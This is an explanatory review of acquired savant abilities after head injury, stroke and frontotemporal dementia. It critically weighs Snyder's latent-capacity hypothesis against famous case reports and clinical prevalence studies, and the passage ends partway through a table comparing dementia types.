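# Acquired savant abilities after brain injury and the latent-capacity hypothesis

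## What are acquired savant abilities, and what does the latent-capacity hypothesis claim?

A successful businessman who had shown no interest in art began to paint at 56, as dementia was setting in. Over the next decade he drew with increasing precision, spent hours on single lines and won awards at local art shows. During the same period he lost the meaning of many words and began to shoplift and insult strangers. The neurologist Bruce Miller and his colleagues described him in *Enhanced artistic creativity with temporal lobe degeneration* (1996) as one of three patients who became accomplished painters after the disease appeared.

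After a head injury, a stroke or the onset of dementia, people with acquired savant syndrome start to paint, play music or calculate at a level that nobody would have predicted from their earlier lives. One explanation is the latent-capacity hypothesis. Allan Snyder argues in *Explaining and inducing savant skills* (2009) that everybody has latent savant skills, which the healthy brain normally suppresses, and that damage to certain parts of the brain can release them.

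### Savant skills: congenital, acquired and sudden

A savant skill is an ability in a narrow domain that lies far above the person's general level. Darold Treffert, a Wisconsin psychiatrist who collected such cases for decades, wrote in *The savant syndrome* (2009) of an "island of genius" in a person with serious mental disabilities. Savant skills appear in only a few areas. *Exploring the familial role of social responsiveness differences* lists music, art, mathematics, mechanical or spatial skills, and calendar calculating, which means naming the weekday for a given date. Because the skill is measured against the person's own general level, it need not be remarkable compared with the abilities of trained musicians or artists, though some savant skills are.

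Acquired savant skills first appear after brain injury or disease in someone who lacked them before, whereas congenital savant skills appear in childhood alongside a developmental disability, often autism. *The Sudden Savant* (Treffert and Ries, 2021) reports 287 documented congenital cases and 32 acquired ones, and *Creative therapy in health and disease* also puts the acquired share at around 10%. These figures count only documented cases and cannot be estimates of how many savants exist, because Treffert's 2009 review allows that as many as one in ten autistic people has some savant skill, which would be far more than 319 people.

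The two forms are harder to tell apart when the injury comes early. In Scientific American's *Accidental Genius*, Treffert traces his interest in acquired cases to the sculptor Alonzo Clemons, who injured his brain in a fall at about the age of three. At that age, there is hardly any record of what a child could or could not do. Adults have a longer record, but calling their abilities "acquired" still depends mostly on relatives' memories and any surviving work from before the injury.

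The definition is also harder to apply to adults with dementia, because it compares a skill with the person's other mental abilities, which are declining. At 68, the businessman scored 15 out of 30 on the mini-mental state examination, a short screening test. His painting stood out partly because it had improved and partly because his other abilities had declined.

Treffert and Ries also proposed the sudden savant, a person whose new skill appears without a known injury or disability. They described eleven people who had written to Treffert's centre or responded to one of his blog posts, then filled in an online survey. The evidence is almost entirely the participants' own accounts. The cases also fit the definition only loosely. Three of the eleven reported an earlier interest in the skill, and six named a possible trigger, including sepsis, early-onset dementia and a head injury 14 years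 earlier. Some may be acquired savants with an unexamined cause. Treffert and Ries concede that "sudden genius" would be a more exact name, since savant syndrome by definition includes some underlying disability.

### The brain regions, frontotemporal dementia and two meanings of "disinhibition"

Most of the argument about acquired skills concerns a few parts of the brain. The frontal lobes, behind the forehead, support planning and social restraint. Scientific American's *A Rare Form of Dementia Can Unleash Creativity* explains that they can inhibit activity in other regions, which is how people keep from saying something rude when they feel like it.

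The left anterior temporal lobe is the front of the left temporal lobe, roughly behind the temple. It matters for concepts, labels and categories, whether they apply to words, pictures or faces. The region is central to Snyder's theory because, he notes, people with damage there lose the names of objects but can still recall the details of how the objects look.

The visual cortex, in the occipital lobes at the back of the brain, processes what the eyes take in. *Prevalence, Timing, and Network Localization of Emergent Visual Creativity in Frontotemporal Dementia* (2023) proposes that enhancement of one part of the visual cortex underlies some patients' new artistic work.

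Frontotemporal dementia (FTD) is a group of diseases that destroy nerve cells in the frontal and temporal lobes, impairing behaviour or language. According to UCSF (2023), it affects about 60,000 Americans and usually begins in a person's 50s or 60s. One form, semantic variant primary progressive aphasia (svPPA), starts in the anterior temporal lobes, typically on the side dominant for language, and erodes knowledge of what words and things mean. Older papers use the term "semantic dementia" or the broader term "temporal variant", which covers disease that largely spares the frontal lobes. Miller's businessman had the temporal variant. A scan showed reduced blood flow in both of his temporal lobes, with the greater reduction on the right, so this founding case alone does not link his abilities specifically to damage on the left.

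Clinicians and theorists use the word "disinhibition" to mean different things. Behavioural disinhibition is a loss of social or impulse control, a symptom that a doctor or relative can observe. Hoffmann, King and Ross (2026), in *Traumatic brain injury and neurological stealth syndromes*, measured it in a registry of 73 people with head injuries by having family members fill in a rating scale. Neural disinhibition is increased activity in a brain region after the loss of another region that suppressed it. Without a measurement of the brain, it can only be inferred. The usual reasoning, given in *Serotonergic Hyperactivity as a Potential Factor in Developmental, Acquired and Drug-Induced Synesthesia*, is that prefrontal areas restrain other regions, so when prefrontal activity drops, activity and connectivity in the undamaged cortex may rise.

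The symptom is poor evidence for the mechanism. The two meanings are easy to confuse because the same patients often show both the symptom and the new skill. But the businessman changed his clothes in public parking lots even though blood flow in his frontal lobes was normal. A man who has stopped caring what people think may also start to hang up his pictures without any change in how his brain handles what he sees.

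### "Privileged access" and where the idea came from

The hypothesis grew out of work on two quite different groups of people. In *Is integer arithmetic fundamental to mental processing?*, Snyder and Mitchell (1999) began with autistic savants who do arithmetic at great speed. Most people learn their native language easily but struggle with multiplication and division. Snyder and Mitchell suggested that the mental machinery for very fast whole-number arithmetic could nonetheless "be within us all", though hard to access, and admitted that they did not know its primary function. According to Discover's *The Inner Savant*, the paper challenged the view that savants get their abilities from compulsive practice, and the neuroscientist Vilayanur Ramachandran recalled that "everyone in the world was skeptical".

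Snyder recounts that he and Mitchell extended the paper's claim beyond arithmetic, arguing that every savant skill exists in everyone and that these skills include absolute pitch (naming a note without a reference tone) and synaesthesia (the triggering of one kind of sensation by another). In Snyder's terms, savants have "privileged access" to lower-level, less-processed information, before the brain packages it into whole concepts and labels. When someone sees a horse, for example, early visual processing detects edges, angles and shading, which the brain uses to identify the horse. The concept "horse" then suppresses those details, on Snyder's account, through what he calls top-down inhibition, leaving the viewer aware of a horse and very little else. He argues that this inhibition fails in savants, so they can still access the edges and angles and use them to draw the horse.

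The latent-capacity hypothesis combines a modest claim, that every brain computes the raw information, with a much stronger one, that losing the inhibition is enough to turn that information into a skill. Few vision scientists would dispute the modest claim. Snyder commits himself to the stronger one, writing that the savant's performance does not depend on active learning, though he also writes that the hypothesis "remains to be proven".

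The hypothesis also draws on Miller's work on dementia, which began three years before the arithmetic paper. *Emergence of artistic talent in frontotemporal dementia* (1998) followed the letter about the businessman. The researchers interviewed 69 patients with FTD and found five who had become visual artists early in the disease. They concluded that artistic skill may undergo a "facilitation" when the anterior temporal lobes fail. This conclusion applies to some patients with a particular disease, and does not show that the other 64 had latent artistic ability, let alone that everyone does.

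Snyder connected the two lines of work by pointing out that researchers had implicated the left anterior temporal lobe both in an autistic savant and in people who became savants with FTD. He considered the sudden appearance of skills in adults with no history of them by far the most compelling argument for his view. A congenital savant might have been born with an unusual brain and abilities that nobody else has, but that explanation is harder to apply to an adult whose brain was ordinary until recently.

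### Three readings of "latent"

Snyder sometimes writes that savant skills are latent in us all, and sometimes that the information is. Treffert and Ries ask whether such capacity might lie dormant in everyone. These are different ideas, and "latent" can have at least three meanings.

A masked skill is a complete ability that something prevents a person from showing. For example, a violinist who knows a sonata thoroughly may freeze in front of an audience. Once the audience leaves, the violinist can play the whole sonata at the first attempt, because the ability was already there.

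Unused information is a weaker condition, in which the system holds the information a task requires but does not use it for that task. Nearly everyone can recognize a friend's face in a crowd, which takes detailed knowledge of the face, but nearly everyone draws it poorly from memory. Snyder uses this example to argue that the brain obviously has the visual information needed for a naturalistic drawing, but that we cannot consciously access it to draw. In another of his examples, reported in Discover, the brain instantly estimates an object's distance from slight differences between the images in the two eyes. People use this estimate all day without being aware of the calculation.

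Readiness to learn means that a person lacks an ability but could acquire it with unusually little practice. For example, a Spanish speaker who has never studied Portuguese cannot speak it, but she will learn it much faster than someone who speaks only Korean. It would still be odd to say that the ability to speak Portuguese had been in her all along.

Suppose a woman takes up painting after a stroke and paints well within a year. If the stroke unmasked an existing skill, her first canvas should have been good. If it gave her the use of information she already held, she might get the proportions of a remembered face right at once but still have clumsy brushwork, since knowing what a face looks like does not train the hand. If it made her readier to learn, her early pictures should look like a beginner's and then improve quickly. All three explanations are compatible with her being unable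 to paint before the stroke and able to paint now, so a case report that gives only this before-and-after comparison does little to distinguish them.

Nor does support for one reading carry over freely to the others. A complete skill includes the information it needs, so proof of a masked skill would also establish that the information was there. The inference does not run backwards. An experiment in which healthy people become better at noticing visual detail would favour unused information, and would leave open whether any of them could produce a decent picture. Rapid progress after an injury would favour readiness to learn, and it would count against a masked skill in that person, who evidently still had something to learn. (Unused information might be one reason for the readiness: someone who already holds the details has less to pick up.)

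The published cases are hard to classify as either learning or unmasking. The businessman began with brightly coloured shapes and improved over a decade, which looks more like learning. Among the eleven sudden savants, five said the compulsion came on within a week, but ten said their ability kept growing afterwards, so at least four reported both a sudden urge and a skill that developed gradually.

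The latent-capacity hypothesis is also a claim about everyone. Even proof that damage had unmasked a finished skill in one patient would show only that this patient had it. Generalizing to other people requires separate evidence from people who weren't selected for their talent.

### Rival explanations

Other explanations of the same cases don't assume that everyone has a hidden skill. One is that brain damage releases a suppressed process. In *Functional Correlates of Musical and Visual Ability in Frontotemporal Dementia* (2000), Miller's group took new skills in dementia as a sign that loss of function in one brain area can release functions elsewhere. The released function might be as general as closer attention to visual detail, and the patient would still have to build a skill from it. Another explanation is that the illness or injury creates a compulsion to draw or play music, and the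 patient develops the skill through long hours of practice. *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism* offers some support from congenital cases, having linked savant talent in autistic adults to obsessive behaviour and to a more careful and engaged way of learning. The most deflationary explanation is that the cases are selectively or poorly reported. In *Dazzled by the Mystery of Mentalism* (2017), Rieznik, Lebedev and Sigman object that research on prodigious performers relies too heavily on anecdotes and overlooks tricks that ordinary people can learn. Hoffmann and colleagues credit nine patients with "superlative" abilities or hyperfunction after a head injury, and count clairvoyance as one patient's ability.

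## How well documented are the cases after head injury and stroke?

Treffert's article in *Scientific American* presents five people who have become the standard examples of acquired savant syndrome: Orlando Serrell, Jason Padgett, Derek Amato, Tony Cicoria and Tommy McHugh. Neurologists often add an unnamed woman who took up painting after a stroke, whom Thomas-Anterion, Creac'h and colleagues described in *De novo artistic activity following insular–SII ischemia* (2010).

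There are clinical papers on only three of the six people. One is the report on the woman. In another, *Seeing mathematics*, Brogaard, Vanni and Silvanto (2013) studied Padgett under the initials JP. The neuroscientist Mark Lythgoe and his colleagues published the third, on McHugh, in 2005. A review by de Souza, Guimarães and colleagues (2014), *Frontal lobe neurology and the creative mind*, summarises the findings on McHugh and the woman. Serrell, Amato and Cicoria are known mainly from interviews and popular articles. The fullest account of Amato is in Fitzgerald's magazine article *Studying Acquired Savant Syndrome May Increase Understanding of Creativity*, which also includes sceptics' views.

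| Person and skill | Earlier experience | Injury | Delay | What researchers examined | Who judged the skill | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serrell: weekdays of dates | None known; he was 10 | Baseball to the head, 1979; he saw no doctor | Noticed after a long spell of headaches | Brain activity | Treffert | Press: Scientific American |
| Padgett: geometric drawing, synaesthesia | Left college; "math-averse" by his own account | Beating and severe concussion, 2002 | "Soon afterward" | Synaesthesia | Treffert, after interviews | Clinical paper on the synaesthesia by Brogaard and colleagues; memoir and press on the mathematics |
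| Amato: piano | Some guitar and drums as a child | Dive into a shallow pool, 2006; severe concussion | Five days | Brain scans | His mother; Treffert, remotely; Brogaard | Press: Fitzgerald |
| Cicoria: piano, composing | Thought of himself as a "rocker" | Lightning strike, 1994 | Craving for music soon after; no date for the skill | Nothing that Treffert mentions | Nobody that Treffert names | Press: Scientific American |
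| McHugh: painting, poetry, sculpture | Builder with no interest in art | Haemorrhage around the brain, 2001 | During recovery | CT scan, cognitive tests | Galleries that showed his work | Clinical paper, by way of de Souza and colleagues; press |
| Unnamed woman: painting | No interest in art | Stroke in the left insula and nearby cortex | After the stroke, in episodes | MRI scan, cognitive tests | The clinicians who reported the case | Clinical paper by Thomas-Anterion and colleagues |

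### Serrell and Padgett

Calendar calculation is the easiest savant skill to check, because every answer is right or wrong. Serrell also says he remembers the weather on each day since his accident, which anyone could check against weather records. Treffert gives no scores for either skill. He reports that brain scans at Columbia University confirmed that Serrell calculates unconsciously and has not memorised the calendar, but he doesn't describe the task or what the scans were compared with.

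That conclusion is doubtful because Serrell names weekdays only for dates since his injury. The rule that links dates to weekdays is the same for 1950 as for 1990, so a person who calculates should manage both. The limit is consistent with him remembering days he lived through, perhaps with some calculation to fill the gaps.

Padgett sold futons before two men beat him outside a karaoke bar in Tacoma. He then began to see and draw geometric images, and later learned that they were fractals, patterns that repeat at every scale. Brogaard and her colleagues credited him with an exceptional ability to draw such figures by hand, but their two investigations, which they called preliminary, dealt with his synaesthesia. One used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. Formulas that gave Padgett an image produced a larger response than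 formulas that did not, and according to the abstract reproduced in the University of Basel's *Struck by genius*, the difference was entirely in the left hemisphere. The researchers also applied magnetic pulses to the parts of his parietal cortex that had responded most, and according to Live Science's *A Beautiful Mind*, his synaesthesia faded or disappeared.

These results support Padgett's report that formulas produce images for him, although a formula he finds vivid may also hold his attention better. They have little bearing on his mathematical ability. New Statesman (2015) repeats a claim that he can do any sum faster than a calculator, but that claim does not appear in the clinical abstract. In a memoir passage quoted in Salon's *His brain injury made him a math genius* (2014), Padgett recalls that Treffert declared him a savant after interviewing him at the office and at home. His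 dislike of mathematics before the attack is weak evidence that he lacked ability, since people avoid subjects for many reasons. He has since taken advanced mathematics courses to understand his own drawings, and he would hardly have needed them if the concussion had released a fully formed mathematical skill.

### Amato and Cicoria

Treffert writes that Amato had no special interest or skill in music and had never touched a piano. But Fitzgerald reports that Amato dabbled with guitar and drums as a child, and that he had several concussions before the one in the pool. Amato therefore had some relevant musical skills before the pool injury, since even a casual guitarist knows some chords and a drummer has practised keeping time with both hands.

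The timing is the strongest part of his case. He slept for most of five days after the accident, then sat down at a friend's keyboard and played for about five hours. The next day his mother listened to him play in a music shop and cried. In phone and video calls over the following 15 years, Treffert told him that he was undoubtedly a musical savant, but never evaluated him in person. Brogaard evaluated him and saw white spots in his prefrontal cortex that suggested scarring from a concussion. She told Fitzgerald that without earlier scans, nobody can be sure that the accident changed his brain in a way that led to the piano playing. She also could not say how far he had become obsessed and then had time to cultivate that obsession.

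Cicoria, an orthopaedic surgeon, was on the telephone when lightning struck him. He had mild memory problems for a week or two and then returned to surgery full-time. Treffert's account best documents a sudden change of taste, in which Cicoria first craved classical music and then wanted to play it. A tune from a dream stayed with him until he wrote it out as a 26-page piano piece. Treffert does not explain when or how Cicoria learned the notation he needed to write it, and he describes no damage to Cicoria's brain.

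### McHugh and the stroke patients

McHugh had been a builder in Liverpool. According to a profile on *A&O READING*, he had also been addicted to heroin and served prison terms for violence. At 51 he had a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed into the space around the brain. He then began filling notebooks with poems and spent much of his time painting and sculpting.

Treffert writes that the bleed damaged the frontal area of McHugh's brain, but de Souza and colleagues report that the CT scan showed no focal injury. They also report that his test results were almost normal apart from difficulties in switching and in inhibiting responses. Those difficulties are common after frontal damage, and a CT scan can miss small or diffuse damage, so Treffert may be right about the region. But he has to infer it from behaviour, so the case is poor evidence about which lesions lead to artistic output. Lythgoe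 and his colleagues titled their paper *Obsessive, prolific artistic output following subarachnoid hemorrhage*, which describes how much McHugh made and how driven he was, but not how good his work was.

Thomas-Anterion's patient has the most precisely located damage of the six. Her stroke affected the left posterior insula, a buried fold of cortex involved in bodily sensation and pain, and the neighbouring secondary somatosensory cortex (SII), which helps to process touch. Her cognitive tests were normal. Thomas-Anterion and colleagues describe a new capacity for painting and an episodic, compulsive need to paint, which they named "hyperpainting". The stroke damage lies outside the left anterior temporal lobe, so the clearest stroke case does not directly support Snyder's choice of region.

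A less famous patient does have damage where Snyder's theory predicts it. *Superlative Artistic Abilities in a Patient With Post-traumatic Brain Injury* (Kunadia, Aughtman and colleagues, 2021) describes a 40-year-old man who crashed an all-terrain vehicle. Scans showed softened, damaged tissue in the lower parts of both frontal lobes and in the left anterior temporal lobe. He began to make art a few months later and was still improving after three years. The only evidence that he had never painted before is his own word, and his physician was the only judge of his eight latest pictures, which the report calls "remarkably outstanding". He and his wife also vouched for other new abilities, including rapping, hosting a radio talk show and cooking remarkable meals. Such a broad change looks more like new drive and confidence than the release of a particular skill.

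In Pacific Standard's *A Blood Clot in the Brain, and an Artist Is Born*, the psychologist Naama Mayseless and her team at the University of Haifa report that a 46-year-old accountant with no training in art began to draw in hospital after a stroke. He felt that he could suddenly see objects in a different perspective. Over eight months the haemorrhage receded, his language returned and his urge to make art dwindled. Because the urge came with the injury and faded as he recovered, the case is stronger evidence of a link between the two than a sudden start alone would be. It is less informative about skill, because researchers have little chance to test how well he can still draw now that he no longer feels like drawing.

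Nearly all these cases lack a body of work from before the damage, which professional artists can supply. The review *Creativity, brain, and art* covers roughly 50 artists with damage mainly on one side of the brain. On the whole they kept producing art, and their creativity neither rose nor fell, whichever side was damaged. There are exceptions, as De Souza and colleagues list a few painters whose work they class as increased after a stroke. Professional artists have also already developed their talent, so they may have less latent capacity left.

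### The eleven sudden savants

The eleven people in the Wisconsin Medical Journal series by Treffert and Ries selected themselves. Eight of them already knew something about savant syndrome when they wrote to the Treffert Center. The center surveyed only people whose descriptions fitted the proposed new syndrome. Thirteen agreed to answer its 34 questions, and these eight did so. The other three came through Treffert's blog post. The survey included no skill test or brain scan.

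Treffert and Ries selected people who reported a sudden new ability, so the finding that all eleven had experienced one is circular. Of the three who reported an earlier interest, one had already made the skill a main hobby, and another had been a "bonfire singer" with crude piano skills. Nine of the eleven reported a gift for art, three for music and two for mathematics, with some naming more than one. The group's average age at onset was about 45.

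One man, an Israeli lawyer of 28, could play simple popular songs by rote. At a piano in a shopping mall he suddenly understood scales and chords, and when he later looked up music theory he found that he already knew most of it. This is about as close as the series comes to a masked skill. It would also have been easy to investigate. A piano teacher could have listened to him play and set him a theory paper, and his friends could have described how he played before. Treffert and Ries give only his recollection. (A lifetime of listening to songs might have taught him a good deal about harmony without his knowing it, which would make this a case of unused information.)

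They also describe a man they excluded from the eleven cases because his abilities vanished. After 25 months in West Germany he knew only basic phrases, but one evening in a bistro he held a conversation in what he remembers as perfect German. It lasted 15 to 20 minutes and ended when he started to wonder how he was doing it. The paper's only evidence for the quality of his German is his own judgment, though by his own account he could not speak the language.

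### Has anyone qualified judged the work?

Pamela Heaton, a psychologist at Goldsmiths, University of London, told Fitzgerald that she is not convinced that acquired savant syndrome exists. She recalled a conference presentation on the subject for which no art expert had evaluated the pictures. She questioned whether drawing obsessively after brain damage counts as savantism if nobody considers the quality of the drawings.

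Her objection applies to most of the cases above. Amato's mother, Kunadia's physician and Treffert all knew about the injury when they formed their opinions, and none of them was acting as an independent expert in art or music. The objection doesn't apply to Serrell's dates, because anyone can check them against a calendar.

McHugh exhibited his work, and Amato makes his living by composing, performing and recording. Defenders can cite this as evidence of the work's quality, but both men's injuries were part of their publicity, and audiences may well be responding to the story as much as to the work.

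A better answer comes from an experiment by de Souza and colleagues, although their patient had dementia, not an injury. She was an 83-year-old retired dental secretary who had never taken much interest in art before she began to draw compulsively every day. Twelve professional artists in Brazil, who knew nothing about her illness or training, rated 20 of her drawings and gave them an average of 6.6 out of 10 for creativity. So some professionals saw merit in such work without knowing the story behind it.

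The artists disagreed widely, however. One artist's scores for creativity averaged 9.6, while three others averaged 3.2, and averages for technique ranged from 0 to 10. The published table also gives two artists identical averages on all nine scales, which looks like a copying error. Leaving one of them out raises the mean for creativity to 6.9. The larger weakness is that de Souza and colleagues compared the woman's drawings only with each other, and they acknowledge that the method yields only relative scores. Her scores rose between 2010 and 2013, as a beginner's might. Without drawings by other untrained people rated alongside hers, nobody can tell whether her mean creativity score of 6.6 is exceptional.

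Researchers could answer Heaton for the injury cases by mixing a patient's pictures with those of uninjured amateurs who had practiced for the same number of hours, and asking experts to rank them blind. Hoffmann and colleagues write that several patients in their head-injury registry supported their claims with documents, including artwork and published books, so material for such a test exists.

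### How rare are the cases?

Before 1980 Treffert could find only a few reports of acquired skills. In one, from 1923, a three-year-old showed extraordinary musical ability after meningitis. In another, a nine-year-old boy began to take apart and modify bicycles after a bullet wound to the left side of his brain. Later totals evidently depend on who is counting and what they accept as proof. By 2018 there were 91 recorded cases, according to Treffert's article in Scientific American. Yet three years later Treffert and Ries still gave the older figure of 32, and Brogaard told Fitzgerald that there were fewer than 50 confirmed cases in the world. She had herself evaluated about ten people like Amato and accepted five.

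Treffert's registry can't show how many cases there are, because it began as a list of people known to one psychiatrist. The abstract of Treffert and Rebedew's *The Savant Syndrome Registry* (2015) reports 319 savants from 33 countries. Of these, 70% came from the United States or Canada, which have about a twentieth of the world's population. If savants elsewhere had come to Treffert's attention at the same rate, he would have had around 4,500 names. Savant skills are unlikely to be that much more common in North America, and people there were probably more likely to have heard of him. *The Savant Syndrome Registry* also includes extrasensory perception among the skills of its congenital savants.

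Some published cases do not describe real people. *The intersection of near-death experiences (NDEs) and traumatic brain injury (TBI)* presents "Alan", who began to write intricate poetry after a car crash, and "Sofia", who discovered a gift for oil painting. The article reports fMRI findings for Alan, but it introduces both as "illustrative composites". A hurried reviewer could easily count them as real cases.

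Hoffmann and colleagues put mild head injuries at 55.9 million worldwide and write that about half of all people have a head injury at some point in their lives. The 55.9 million makes sense as a yearly figure, because half of eight billion people, spread over a 70-year lifetime, comes to about 57 million a year. The 91 recorded cases equal about one for every 614,000 mild head injuries in a single year. The rate of recorded cases per injury is even lower, because the cases accumulated over decades and some followed strokes or dementia.

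Strokes are common too. Piechowski-Jozwiak and Bogousslavsky, in *Stroke and the Arts*, give the lifetime risk as 24.9%. De Souza and colleagues searched the medical literature up to 2014 for neurological patients whose art had changed and found 53. Only two of these, Thomas-Anterion's patient and McHugh, had become artists after a stroke or haemorrhage. The search was not systematic, but it suggests that doctors had published few such reports.

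Many more cases may never reach a journal. Hoffmann and colleagues write that patients and families rarely mention unusual symptoms of this kind unless a doctor asks. His team did ask, and found "superlative" abilities in nine of the 73 patients in its registry (12%). The nine include a stand-up comedian, a person who became fluent in five languages and someone who produced language and music with the help of AI. The team saw no obvious savants, but in a group this small, that result is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as about 4% among similar patients. The patients were also far from typical of people with head injuries. Doctors had referred them to a cognitive neurology clinic, most were men, and many were combat veterans. The study had no comparison group.

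The rates of 12% and one in 614,000 differ by a factor of about 75,000. Much of that gap must come from differences in what was counted as an ability and how thoroughly researchers looked. Neither figure estimates how often a head injury produces a savant. To estimate that, researchers would have to follow an unselected group of injured people and a similar uninjured group, and test everyone in both.

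The uninjured group matters because people also discover talents for other reasons. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each year one adult in a million unexpectedly takes up art or music and becomes strikingly good at it. Among 55.9 million newly injured people, about 56 would do so within a year of their injury by coincidence alone. Within two years, there would be more of these coincidences than all the cases Treffert recorded. Only about one of the 56 would start within a week of the injury, however, so a short delay is much stronger evidence against coincidence than a long one. Amato's five-day delay is therefore hard to attribute to chance, which much more easily explains abilities that emerged "years and even decades" later, as some did in Hoffmann's clinic.

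### What can so low a rate show about everyone?

Treffert writes that acquired savants are strong evidence that "a deep well of brain potential resides within us all". In a commentary on Thomas-Anterion's patient for IASP, the International Association for the Study of Pain, a doctoral student speculated that "every Joe and Joanne" might one day have an artistic streak brought out by brain stimulation. Both move from a handful of people to the whole species. The recorded rate can't support that step, because it is the product of three unknown quantities:

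recorded rate = L × r × q

Here L is the share of people who have a latent skill, r is the chance that an injury releases it in someone who has it, and q is the chance that anyone records the case. Dividing the 91 cases by one year's injuries gives a recorded rate of about 1.6 per million. The number of recorded cases would be the same if everyone had a latent skill (L = 1) and r × q were 1.6 per million, or if only one person in a thousand had one and r × q were 1.6 per thousand.

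For the same reason, rarity does not refute the latent-capacity hypothesis. Its defenders can argue that r is tiny because an injury would have to disable whatever holds the skill back while sparing the skill itself, and the person would then have to try painting or playing the piano. This is a fair defence, but it is harder to sustain if whatever holds the skill back is in a specific part of the brain. Snyder places it in the left anterior temporal lobe, and according to Hoffmann and colleagues, head injuries are especially prone to damage the anterior temporal lobes and the lower frontal lobes. Many people must therefore have damage roughly like that of Kunadia's patient. If they all had a masked skill, neurosurgeons should often see new artists. Bernard Bendok, a neurosurgeon at the Mayo Clinic, told Fitzgerald that he has never had a patient with a brain injury who suddenly became a virtuoso.

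Snyder could reply that the damage has to be of a particular kind and extent, or that no one asks these patients to draw. Researchers could test that reply by asking every new patient with damage to the left anterior temporal lobe to draw, and having experts blindly compare the drawings with those of patients whose damage is elsewhere. Accidents rarely damage only that region, but some forms of dementia begin there.

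## How often does new artistic work appear in dementia, and what happens in the brain?

The semantic variant of frontotemporal dementia damages the region where Snyder places the mechanism that suppresses savant skills. Clinics follow these patients closely and ask their families about changes in behaviour, so a patient who takes up painting is less likely to go unnoticed than someone who does so after a head injury. If Snyder is right, dementia specialists should often see patients who have begun making art.

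### Miller's painters and the Boléro patient

Miller's early reports made new art in dementia look fairly common. All three painters in his 1996 letter had the temporal variant. The five visual artists he found two years later made up 7% of the patients in that study. One patient, apparently the businessman, is in both reports. Not all five were new to art. The table of published cases compiled by de Souza and colleagues lists one as a sculptor with an earlier interest in art. Another had occasionally written novels and took up photography after developing the frontal variant, taking pictures compulsively in search of a "perfect image". The same compulsiveness led to socially inappropriate behaviour and eventually to life in an institution.

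*Creative therapy in health and disease* gives a much higher figure, 17% of 69 patients, or about twelve. The figure probably comes from Miller's 2000 paper, which covered musical as well as visual ability and included patients who had kept a talent they already had. De Souza and colleagues list six such patients, including two inventors and a bridge player. These patients are not evidence that dementia can make someone an artist.

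The best-known case is Anne Adams, a Canadian scientist whom William Seeley and his colleagues described in *Unravelling Boléro* (2008). The title refers to Maurice Ravel's orchestral piece, which Adams turned into a painting. She had primary progressive aphasia, a dementia that first impairs language, and Ravel may have had a related illness. De Souza and colleagues list her as having the non-fluent form, in which speech becomes halting. Her brain had shrunk mainly in the left frontal lobe, so her case, like that of Thomas-Anterion's stroke patient, does not directly support Snyder's choice of region.

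Adams also had ordinary reasons to take up painting. According to Potter (2008), in *Much Madness is Divinest Sense*, she already loved music and the arts. At 46 she left science to nurse her son after a car crash. When he recovered much faster than expected, she decided to pursue other interests instead of returning. De Souza and colleagues class her art as "increased", which fits this history better than "new" would.

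### One patient in forty

Miller's centre at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) has since produced a better estimate. For *Prevalence, Timing, and Network Localization of Emergent Visual Creativity in Frontotemporal Dementia*, Adit Friedberg, Miller and colleagues reviewed the records of patients with FTD or a closely related disease whom the centre had seen between 2002 and 2019. Records were available for 689 of the 734 patients. One neurologist searched them for a new artistic skill, a large increase in output, or a change of style that the loss of knowledge about words and objects could not explain. Two other raters checked a sample of 68 patients and largely agreed with the neurologist.

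Seventeen of the 689 patients qualified, or 2.5%. With so few cases, the true rate among similar patients could plausibly be between about 1.5% and 4%. Eight of the 17 were among the 120 patients with the semantic variant (6.7%), and nine were among the other 569 (1.6%). If new artistic work were equally common in both groups, so many of the 17 would have the semantic variant less than 1% of the time. The link with the semantic variant is probably real, although clinicians who knew Miller's work may have been more likely to ask these patients about art.

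Only eight of the 17 artists had no past interest in art, and they make up 1.2% of the 689. They are not necessarily the same eight people who had the semantic variant. Of the other nine artists, seven had shown some interest in visual or other art, and two were already artists but changed their style. The work did not have to be good to meet any of the three criteria.

Nobody knows how 1.2% compares with the rate in healthy people. Friedberg and colleagues included healthy volunteers in the brain scans but did not report how many had recently taken up painting. Many people retire and look for hobbies at about the age when FTD usually begins. But retirement is a poor explanation for why new artistic work is four times as common in the semantic variant as in the other diseases.

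Most of the 17 patients began making art around the time of their first symptoms or soon afterwards, but four began earlier. (The paper gives this as 32.5%, but four of 17 is 23.5%.) The disease may already have been affecting those four, since a slow dementia has no clear starting date. Or some of them might have taken up art anyway.

These figures allow a better estimate from the formula for the recorded rate, L × r × q, because careful records bring q, the chance that anyone records a case, much closer to 1. If q were 1, L × r would be 6.7% in the semantic variant. If everyone has a latent skill (L = 1), the disease would then release it in only one patient in 15, even though it damages the region that Snyder names. Snyder could answer that the disease also destroys abilities that a painter needs, or that most patients never try to paint. The records identify patients who took up art,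 but not those who would have been good at it if they had tried.

### What the artists made and how they did on tests

Friedberg and colleagues collected work from 11 of the 17 patients. The work included paintings, quilts, jewellery, pottery and sculpture. The patients often used bright colours and rarely focused on human faces. When they did draw people or animals, the expressions were often bizarre.

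Two patients with the semantic variant made sculptures of animals that lacked the features of any particular species. This fits poorly with Snyder's account, in which someone who loses the concept of a horse should gain better access to a horse's edges and angles. These two patients seem to have lost the details along with the concept. Snyder might reply that they were working from memory and could have copied a real animal accurately. Nobody appears to have tested whether they could.

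Friedberg and colleagues matched each artistic patient with three others who had the same diagnosis and were similar in stage of disease, age, sex, handedness and education. When asked to copy a complicated figure, the artists averaged 15.3 points out of 17 and the comparison patients 14.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The artists were clearly better at drawing the figure from memory ten minutes later, averaging 9.9 points to 6.4. But they also remembered more words from a list and scored higher on the mini-mental state examination, by 27.1 to 22.7. Better general memory could account for their advantage in drawing from memory. The copying test gave no sign of unusual talent, but it is crude and both groups scored close to the maximum, so it could easily have missed one.

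### The contrast with Alzheimer's disease

If any dementia could turn people into artists, Alzheimer's disease should do so too. De Souza and colleagues sorted the 53 patients in their review by diagnosis and by what had happened to their abilities, mostly in visual art but sometimes in music, writing or invention. The 41 patients with dementias of these four kinds divide as follows:

| Diagnosis | Patients | New | Increased | Preserved | Declined |
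|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTD, temporal variant | 19 | 11 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| FTD, behavioural variant | 10 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Non-fluent aphasia | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

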